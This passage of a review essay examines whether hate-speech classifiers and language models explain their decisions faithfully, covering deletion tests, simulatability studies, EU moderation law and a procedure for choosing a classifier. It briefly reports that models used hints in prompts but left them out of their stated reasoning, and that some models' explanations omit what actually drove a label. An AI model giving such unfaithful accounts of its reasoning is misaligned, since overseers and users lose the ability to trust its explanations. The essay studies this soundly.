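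Herrewijnen and colleagues add that deletion tests are poorly suited to language models. A model may refuse to process a damaged text, change its answer because a comma is missing, or give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. It may also keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word is deleted, by relying on what it learned in training. In that last case, though, the test is still useful, because an explanation that names the deleted words is probably unfaithful.

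### Deleting the words that a model names

Carvalho and colleagues avoided using probabilities by measuring F1 before and after deletion. They used the Portuguese Instagram comments in the HateBRXplain dataset, half of which are offensive. They trained two tree ensembles, random forest and XGBoost, on the comments, but only prompted two small language models, LLaMa3 (8 billion parameters, 2024) and Gemma3 (12 billion parameters, 2025).

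| Classifier | Deleted words | F1 before | F1 after | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.79 | 0.40 | 39 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.79 | 0.51 | 28 |
| Random forest | Human rationale | 0.79 | 0.54 | 25 |
| Random forest | Random | 0.79 | 0.60 | 19 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.79 | 0.42 | 37 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.79 | 0.51 | 28 |
| XGBoost | Human rationale | 0.79 | 0.52 | 27 |
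| XGBoost | Random | 0.79 | 0.61 | 18 |
| LLaMa3 | Its own list of words | 0.82 | 0.61 | 21 |
| LLaMa3 | Its own words and phrases | 0.82 | 0.62 | 20 |
| Gemma3 | Its own list of words | 0.87 | 0.65 | 22 |
| Gemma3 | Its own words and phrases | 0.87 | 0.64 | 23 |

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME give more faithful explanations than language models do. Their results don't show that the most accurate classifiers are the least faithfully explained, even though the language models start with higher accuracy and lose less of it. The language models differ from the tree ensembles in both the classifier and the explanation method. Nobody applied SHAP or LIME to Gemma3, so a poor explanation method could account for the whole gap. LIME only needs repeated queries, so the researchers could have run it on Gemma3.

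The two language models also don't fit the supposed pattern when compared with each other, because Gemma3 is more accurate than LLaMa3 and loses slightly more F1. Gemma3 comes last only on a second measure, the distance between the final F1 and 0.50, which Carvalho and colleagues treat as random behaviour. A high starting F1 puts a model at a disadvantage on that measure. Final scores of 0.40 and 0.60 also count as equal, so SHAP and random deletion tie at 10 points on the random forest.

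The number of deleted words differed too. For the random forest, SHAP selected an average of about 12 words from comments that average only 12 to 15. LLaMa3 selected 2.5 to 3.5 words and Gemma3 about 4. When a deletion left too little text, Carvalho and colleagues automatically set the label to "not offensive". Giving every comment that label would produce a macro-F1 of 0.33 on balanced data, not far below the random forest's 0.40.

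For XGBoost, the reported average is 4.2 words under SHAP, the same as under LIME and random deletion. This suggests that 4.2 is an average over several fixed lengths rather than the number of words deleted to produce the 37-point fall. That fall was also the largest across 12 settings for choosing how many words to delete, while each language model had only one list per prompt.

The most important gap is that nobody tested the language models with random words deleted. Deleting up to seven random words lowered the tree ensembles' scores by 18 or 19 points. Gemma3's own list would look informative if deleting four random words lowered its score by only 5 points, but almost worthless if the drop were 20. The tree ensembles may also react differently to missing words than language models do, because they ignore word order and so aren't affected by broken grammar.

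The study therefore doesn't show whether the classifier, the explanation method or the amount of deletion caused the gap. The explanation methods did choose different kinds of words. The language models named an average of only 0.2 to 0.5 function words, such as "and" or "that", per comment, while SHAP averaged 1.2 on XGBoost and 4.4 on the random forest. This is expected when a prompt asks for a justification, because function words rarely justify a label, even if they influenced it.

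### HateXScore: explanation quality beside accuracy

Many evaluations of hate-speech explanations measure whether people like them. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, for example, used human evaluation to assess explanations in English, French and Greek, which is informative about plausibility. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, include a deletion test in their score, which is the average of four components:

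- **Explicit conclusion:** 1 if the explanation states whether the text is hateful, otherwise 0.
- **Quotation faithfulness:** the absolute change in the model's probability after masking the words that the explanation quotes. For a "not hateful" label, the score is one minus this change.
- **Target group:** 1 if the explanation names a protected group from a chosen list, otherwise 0.
- **Consistency:** for a "hateful" label, 1 if quotation faithfulness is at least 0.3 and the explanation names a group. For a "not hateful" label, 1 if quotation faithfulness is below 0.3 and the explanation names no group.

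Only quotation faithfulness directly tests what drove the decision, and it counts again as part of consistency. The formulas also treat the two labels unequally. If masking a quotation has no effect on a "not hateful" label, quotation faithfulness is 1, but the explanation fails the consistency check, which requires a score below 0.3. An explanation of a "not hateful" label therefore can't score above 0.75 overall, while one of a "hateful" label can score 1. A model's average may depend partly on how often it answers "hateful".

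Hu and Lee tested seven language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Gemma. The table gives rank correlations between accuracy and explanation scores, calculated from their results on the four English datasets.

| Dataset | Kind of hate | Most accurate model | Accuracy and HateXScore | Accuracy and quotation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Explicit | GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.54 |
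| HateCheck | Explicit | LLaMA-8B | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Latent Hatred | Implicit | GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| HASOC | Implicit | Gemma-27B | −0.11 | −0.46 |

GPT-4o has the highest explanation score (HateXScore) on all four datasets. For explicit hate, more accurate models tend to have higher explanation scores, but with only seven models the correlations are not significant. The two implicit-hate datasets differ from each other, so how explicit the hate is doesn't predict whether the accuracy and explanation rankings will match. On Latent Hatred the rankings are nearly identical, while on HASOC GPT-4o has the best explanation score (0.832) and the worst accuracy (0.562).

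The Gemma models give clearer evidence of a conflict. On all four datasets, the version with 27 billion parameters is more accurate than the one with 9 billion but has lower quotation faithfulness. On HateCheck, accuracy rises from 0.838 to 0.851 while quotation faithfulness falls from 0.554 to 0.334.

Hu and Lee also checked HateXScore against human judgement. When a model disagreed with the dataset's label, annotators sided with the model in 74.8% of cases with a score above 0.5, and in 22.7% of the others. They see the score as a way to find doubtful labels. But the annotators could see the model's explanation, so a persuasive explanation may also have influenced their judgement.

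### Do better models explain themselves more faithfully?

One way to test a self-explanation with labels alone is to have the model edit the text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify a film review or a pair of sentences, then make the smallest edit that would change their own label. They gave the edited text back to the same model and counted how often the label changed.

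The ten models came from two older open families, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5, and ranged from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Larger models did much better, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Each doubling in size raised success by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify its key reasons before editing brought the edits closer to human rationales but made them less likely to change the label, so the explanations became more plausible but less faithful.

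Larger models may do better partly because they are better at editing text, rather than at predicting their own labels. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would change the label from almost any sentiment classifier, so choosing that edit requires little information about the particular classifier. Kalyvas and colleagues measured size, not accuracy, and did not have one model edit texts to change another model's labels.

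Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included a comparison of that kind and newer models. They asked 18 models yes/no questions about short descriptions of people, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Another language model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer to a similar question in which up to two facts about the person differed. A faithful explanation should make that guess more accurate. If the predictor's accuracy is *A₀* without the explanation and *A₁* with it, the score is

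$$\text{normalised simulatability gain}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the five predictors' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This gain of 9.55 points is 34.7% of the possible 27.5, so the explanations fixed about a third of the predictors' mistakes. The table also shows how often an explanation was "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it.

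| Model | Accuracy (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Highly misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 48.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55.1 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.4 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.8 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

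Every model's explanations helped on average. In the Qwen family, the gain rose steadily with size, but Claude Opus scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet, and Gemini 3 Pro below Gemini 3 Flash. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and gain was about 0.1. Gemma 3 4B had the largest gain, 36.5%, with an accuracy of 52.6%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that the link with size no longer holds above a modest level of capability. They ran the experiments in January 2026, so the results don't cover the newest models.

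To test whether a model's explanations contain special information about itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations worked better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence against the claim that models have no access to their own decision process. But the advantage is small, because the replacements still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Another capable model could therefore have supplied most of the reasoning that makes a self-explanation useful.

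The gain was also much smaller on questions about values and social groups. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. On a text dataset about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and only 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Classifying hate speech may be closer to these questions than to diagnosing diabetes.

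In another common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models used such hints but often left them out of their reasoning. The measured rate depends heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the rates from two of the methods differed by 30.6 percentage points. A trend across studies that used different judges could therefore be due to the differences in judging.

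Training for faithfulness may matter, in addition to general capability. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used an attribution method to find one-word explanations likely to be faithful, then trained language models to produce them. Across three classification tasks, the improvement in faithfulness carried over between three styles of explanation. However, the attribution method limited the quality of the training targets.

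### Different reasons for the same sentence

The hate-speech experiment by Wang and Song shows how an accurate model's reasons can change when they shouldn't. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups in turn, including women, Muslims and trans people. Because the rest of the sentence stayed the same, any difference between groups had to come from the group's name.

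All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts) above 0.95. But changing the targeted group changed the label in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview and 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash. Both missed hate against women more often than identical hate against other groups. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. Its stated reasons differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women.

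The phrase "like you" appears in both versions, so it can't explain the difference in labels by itself. The explanation left out which group the sentence named, and that was what changed the decision. Hy4 may have interpreted "women like you" as being about one person, in which case its explanation was accurate for that sentence but incomplete. Wang and Song treat the stated reasons only as the model's purported rule, not as a faithful account of its computation.

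Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't remove the gap. The extra rate at which Hy4 missed hate against women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. Accuracy also didn't predict consistency. MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy but changed its label in only 0.9% of the hateful templates. The four models' balanced accuracies were too close for their order to mean much, though, ranging from 0.953 for MiniMax to 0.966 for DeepSeek.

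Self-explanations can also be least faithful when the label is wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. With a plain prompt, Claude 4.6's faithfulness was 0.47 worse on wrong answers than on right ones, and with step-by-step reasoning it was 0.48 worse. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut the gap to 0.09. ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1 had gaps of at most 0.05, and post-hoc explanation methods had almost none.

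## How should a content-moderation team choose between classifiers?

A moderation team should first rule out classifiers that make too many serious mistakes, then choose among the rest by how faithful their explanations are. Accuracy comes first because it affects every comment, while an explanation matters only when someone uses it. Faithfulness matters most when a user contests an automatic removal or an auditor looks for bias, and least when a moderator judges the comment independently.

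### Who uses the explanations

When a classifier removes a comment automatically, the user needs a faithful explanation to know what to change or contest. Suppose the classifier removed the comment because it named a religion, but the notice highlights the word "stupid". The user deletes "stupid" and reposts the comment, and the classifier removes it again. An appeal defending "stupid" would also fail to address the classifier's actual mistake.

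*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes a common arrangement in which platforms immediately remove whatever the system flags with high confidence, while human moderators handle other reports and appeals. These moderators have to decide whether a comment breaks the rules, regardless of what the classifier computed. A plausible explanation can help them by pointing to the relevant words, even if the classifier relied on others. But a convincing explanation of a wrong label may persuade them to confirm it.

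Auditors need faithful explanations most, because an audit evaluates the classifier rather than any one comment. If a false explanation misleads an auditor, thousands of wrong removals can stay in place, whereas one given during an appeal can affect that user's case.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's main law on moderation is the *Digital Services Act* (2022). Under Article 17, hosting services must send affected users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they remove or demote content, stop payments, or suspend a service or an account. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) lists what every statement must contain: the type of restriction, the facts and circumstances behind it, the law or platform rule at issue, why the content conflicts with that law or rule, and how to appeal. Where relevant, the statement must also mention the use of automated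 means. Exceptions include deceptive commercial spam and users whose contact details the service doesn't have.

This list doesn't include a score for each word. The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and must let the user appeal effectively. For a long post, that could reasonably mean quoting the offending passage. But the passage that breaks a rule isn't necessarily the one that led to the classifier's decision, so a platform could quote it without knowing how the classifier reached that decision.

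The duty to give the facts "relied on in taking the decision" comes closer to requiring faithfulness. Husovec's example of such a fact is whether the decision followed a complaint or the platform's own investigation, which is still far from an attribution. Husovec also notes that an automated system may write the statement, and expects large platforms to use one.

Online platforms must also handle appeals. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 20, under which a platform must reverse a decision when the complaint shows it was wrong, and must give the user a reasoned reply. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform can't take them "solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) pointed out that this wording may allow staff to supervise the process at a high level without examining every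 complaint. If a platform does this, faithful explanations matter more, because an appeal may fail without anyone having read the comment.

### Does the AI Act treat moderation as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, but moderation classifiers generally aren't among them, although some papers assert that they are. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Moderating a platform's comments isn't one of the listed uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, so a use doesn't become high-risk just because its mistakes are serious. The Act's other high-risk category covers regulated products and their safety components,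 which doesn't fit moderation either.

The Annex III entries closest to content moderation concern elections and dispute resolution. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election or how people vote. The guidelines exclude general recommender systems that affect political opinions only incidentally, and a classifier that removes abuse during a campaign seems to be excluded for the same reason. A tool that helps a dispute-resolution body interpret facts and apply the law counts as high-risk only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Because risk status depends on intended purpose, the same text classifier could be high-risk if a company sold it for screening job applicants.

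The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on them until 23 July, so the final wording may differ. Annex III is already law. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, did not change the annex but postponed the duties for its systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into very large platforms, assessment starts with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act.

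Neither law requires a word-level explanation of a moderation decision, so a team that wants faithful explanations needs a practical reason for them. Even for the high-risk uses in Annex III, the AI Act's right to an explanation covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### How moderators use explanations

The best evidence on professional moderators comes from Calabrese and colleagues, who tested 25 of them at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts. A third came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with highlights that marked, for instance, the target of the abuse and the dehumanising phrase.

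The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average. Over a million reviews, that is about 370 hours. The policy rule made no measurable difference to speed, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt. Neither type of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

These explanations came from human annotation, with some manual editing, because the best available model for the task had an F1 of only 53%. The time saved is therefore evidence that explanations are useful when they are right about the post. It isn't evidence about faithfulness, since there was no classifier for the explanations to describe. A team could get the same benefit from a separate tool that marks the relevant words, if the tool was good enough and nobody presented its output as the classifier's reasons.

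Calabrese and colleagues also included deliberate errors. In each setting, 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The moderators' accuracy on these posts didn't change significantly either, which is reassuring. But these moderators were all experienced, and Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

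Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, gives more reason for concern. Eight people rated 100 hate-speech decisions under four conditions: BERT's label alone, an explanation by a GPT model, one by a GPT model given BERT's label, and one by a GPT model given both the label and SHAP scores. They trusted the written explanations more than the bare label. When the classification was wrong, their trust was still 96% to 98% as high as when it was correct.

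The participants' ratings of faithfulness also had almost no correlation with Aziz's own measure of it. That measure was based on human rationales, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility. The participants couldn't tell which explanations matched the words that annotators had marked, but this doesn't show whether people can recognise a faithful explanation. Adding SHAP scores made explanations seem slightly more faithful without helping participants judge them. Although the study had only eight participants, its result is a good reason not to choose a classifier by asking moderators which explanations they trust.

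### Explanations as a guide to bias

An auditor can test a classifier for bias without any explanation, by replacing the group named in a comment and measuring how the probability changes. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, call this change individual unfairness. For a comment *x* that names group *g*, with predicted label *ŷ* and a set of groups *G*,

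$$\text{IU}(x)=\left|\,f_{\hat y}(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\ne g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big)\right|$$

where *x* with the superscript *g′* is the same comment about group *g′*. If a classifier gives "toxic" 0.90 for a comment about one religion and 0.60 and 0.70 for the same comment about two others, the unfairness is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25.

Wang and colleagues then asked whether attributions could reveal the same bias. Their warning sign was the largest attribution on any word that names a group. They tested 16 variants of explanation methods on five models and two datasets of online comments.

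The better methods worked well for finding biased predictions within one model. Among the language model Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race, average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the half with the higher gradient scores and 0.09 in the other half. Asking the model directly which predictions were biased was much less useful. It labeled only 86 of its 4,000 predictions as biased, and those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest.

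Explanations also helped to reduce bias. Wang and colleagues added a training penalty for high attributions on group words, which narrowed several gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. But after this training, attention scores became much worse at detecting bias, especially when the penalty itself used attention, while deletion and some gradient methods held up.

Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest model. Wang and colleagues ranked seven BERT-type models and four versions of each language model by their average attribution on group words. No explanation method consistently matched simply measuring individual unfairness on 200 to 500 validation comments, which ranked the language models perfectly. They suspect that methods for reducing bias also change the attributions, so a low score may mean different things in different models. A team should therefore measure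 unfairness directly when deciding which classifier is fairer, and use explanations to find suspicious decisions by a single classifier.

How well a method detected bias also didn't depend on its faithfulness, probably because a bias audit concerns a few known words, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency test whichever words the method ranks highest. This weakens the argument that auditors should pick the method with the best faithfulness score.

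### Explanations of correct and incorrect decisions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) examined SHAP and integrated gradients on a RoBERTa classifier that was right on 94% of 4,000 comments from news sites. Only 316 of the comments were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right on 92%. The classifier caught 196 of the toxic comments and missed 120. It also flagged 118 harmless ones, so more than a third of its flags were mistakes.

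In the false alarms, SHAP sometimes attributed the flag mostly to a single charged word, such as a swear word or a political term. In the missed comments, where the hostility was indirect, the attributions were weak and spread out. SHAP's explanations of correct flags also focused on a few words, usually insults, so a moderator can't spot a false alarm from that pattern alone and still has to judge whether the words are abusive in context. Dhara and Sheth chose a few representative examples and didn't measure faithfulness, so these patterns are best used as ideas to test.

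### A choice between two models

In the Portuguese comparison by Salles and colleagues, BERTimbau made 59 mistakes on 700 comments and DistilBERTimbau made 70, but DistilBERTimbau scored much higher on comprehensiveness. The accuracy gap is 1.57 percentage points, or about 15,700 more errors per million comments. Suppose for now that both differences are real and that DistilBERTimbau's explanations are more faithful.

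Imagine a platform with a million reported comments, half of which break the rules, as in the dataset. Each model removes about 500,000 of them. Better explanations make up for the extra errors if

$$a\,q\,R\,w > d\,c$$

where *R* is the number of removals, *a* is the share that users appeal, and *q* is the share of appeals in which the better explanation turns a wrong outcome into a right one. The cost of a wrong outcome on appeal is *w*, the number of extra errors is *d*, and their average cost is *c*. The table assumes that *q* is 5%. None of the studies above measured this share, and the results with moderators suggest that 5% may be generous.

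| Share of removals appealed | Appeals | Wrong outcomes avoided | Cost ratio *w/c* at which the models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 250 | 63 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 12,500 | 1.3 |

If users appeal 1% of removals, a wrong outcome on appeal would have to be 63 times as harmful as an ordinary error, a ratio that is hard to defend. If they appeal 10%, the ratio is 6.3, which might be reasonable for appeals over closed accounts or lost income, but not for appeals over single comments. BERTimbau is the better choice in most versions of this example.

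The types of error each model makes can reverse that result, even without considering explanations. Suppose BERTimbau's 59 mistakes were 40 wrong removals and 19 missed insults, while DistilBERTimbau's 70 were 20 wrong removals and 50 missed insults. If a wrong removal does more than 1.55 times as much harm as a missed insult, DistilBERTimbau does less harm overall despite being less accurate.

The figure of 15,700 also depends on how common offensive comments are. If the platform ran the classifier on all comments and only 5% were offensive, the effect of the 11 extra mistakes would depend on their type. DistilBERTimbau would make about 1,600 more errors per million comments if all 11 were missed insults, and about 29,900 more if all were false alarms.

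Finally, the accuracy gap may not be real. If BERTimbau alone was right on 36 of the 700 comments and DistilBERTimbau alone on 25, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 3.8 points. Per million comments, BERTimbau could make anywhere from 37,600 fewer errors than DistilBERTimbau to 6,100 more. At these rates, the team would need about 2,800 labelled comments for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.57 points.

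The labels are also uncertain. Muscato and colleagues report that agreement between annotators was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the 11 extra mistakes may therefore be on comments that reasonable people would label differently. If the models are about equally accurate, even a small benefit from better explanations is enough reason to choose DistilBERTimbau. However, its lead in comprehensiveness is also based on a single reported result for each model.

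### A procedure for choosing

The team should set minimum standards for accuracy before anyone looks at the explanations, so that nobody can change them to favour a particular classifier. The standards should cover the share of offensive comments that the classifier catches and the share of its flags that are wrong, because Dhara and Sheth's classifier would pass many tests based on accuracy alone. The team should test each classifier on a random sample of the platform's comments, labelled by the platform's own trained moderators.

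It is better to set the floor as a margin below the best model, such as 3 points, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that margin. If the floor instead admitted every model "not significantly worse than the best", a small test set would let weaker models pass, since almost no difference is significant on 200 comments. In the example, DistilBERTimbau fails on 700 comments because the interval reaches 3.8 points. If the rates stayed the same on 2,800 comments, the interval would run from 0.5 to 2.7 points and the model would pass.

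The next step is to compare faithfulness among the models above the floor, using comments whose removal users have disputed, because someone will read those explanations. The comparison should include only comments that all the remaining models flag, so that every explanation is for the same decision. A fair comparison also needs controls such as equal rationale lengths, random-word baselines and several training runs.

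A simple extra test is to replace the words given as the reason for removal with neutral ones and check whether the comment would then stay up. This answers the user's question directly, but it favors models that depend on a single word.

Disputed cases should stay out of the accuracy test. They come from the current classifier's decisions and contain an unusual number of its mistakes, so almost any new model would look better on them. They also overrepresent people who know how to appeal. Testing the explanations on some uncontested removals as well would show whether they are equally faithful for people who don't appeal.

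The last check is error rates by group. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) computes two rates from the comments that refer to each group *g*:

$$\text{FPR}_g=\frac{\text{FP}_g}{\text{FP}_g+\text{TN}_g}\qquad \text{FNR}_g=\frac{\text{FN}_g}{\text{FN}_g+\text{TP}_g}$$

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful ones that it misses. A model with good overall accuracy can still remove far more harmless comments about one religion than about another. A large gap between groups should rule out a model, however good its explanations are.

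These rates need more data than teams may expect. With 200 harmless comments about each of two groups and false positive rates near 10%, the difference must be about 6 percentage points to be significant. Wang and colleagues found that gaps in group error rates on their validation comments predicted the ranking of models on test data no better than chance. Individual unfairness was much more predictable, so the team should measure it too.

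One measure can't replace the other, though. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped, its individual unfairness on race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But their measure of the gap in false negative rates rose from 10.0 to 18.5, and their measure for false positive rates from 0.5 to 5.9.

### The case for the most accurate model

Some teams may reasonably choose the most accurate model without comparing faithfulness. Every comment gets a label but few lead to an appeal, and a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes that need correcting. The law doesn't require word scores, moderators can work faster with explanations from another source, and differences in faithfulness scores between models are hard to interpret.

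The team can also test an accurate model directly. When a user appeals, software can delete or replace the suspicious words and rerun the classifier. Doing this for 5,000 appeals takes very little computation compared with classifying a million comments.

Direct tests only find problems that someone thought to test for. An auditor who suspects bias against a religion can swap the names of religions, but without LIME, nobody would have thought to test the word "Posting" in the religion classifier that relied on email headers. If a team expects its classifier to use unknown shortcuts like this, for example because the training data came from a different platform, faithful explanations are worth some loss of accuracy.

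### The case for a model that is interpretable by design

Rudin proposes instead using a model that needs no post-hoc explanation. A logistic regression on words adds up one weight per word to get the log-odds, so a notice can give the exact contribution of every word. An auditor can also look up the weight the model gives to the name of a religion. As long as the notice reports the weights correctly, it can't misdescribe the calculation.

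How much accuracy a team loses by choosing logistic regression depends on the task. In the French news experiment, it was at least 6.5 points less accurate than the best neural models, and a gap that size would mean 65,000 more errors per million comments. Moderation may be just as hard for logistic regression, because a model with one weight per word can't distinguish a quoted insult from a direct one. Exact explanations also help people evade the filter by showing them which words to misspell. A faithful explanation of a neural model has the same drawback.

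Interpretable models are most attractive for narrow rules, such as blocking known spam links or a short list of slurs that the platform never allows. A team could use one to remove the clear cases and send everything else to a more accurate classifier and human reviewers. Users whose comments it removed would automatically get the exact reason, and the team could check post-hoc explanations only for the comments that need a more complicated model.
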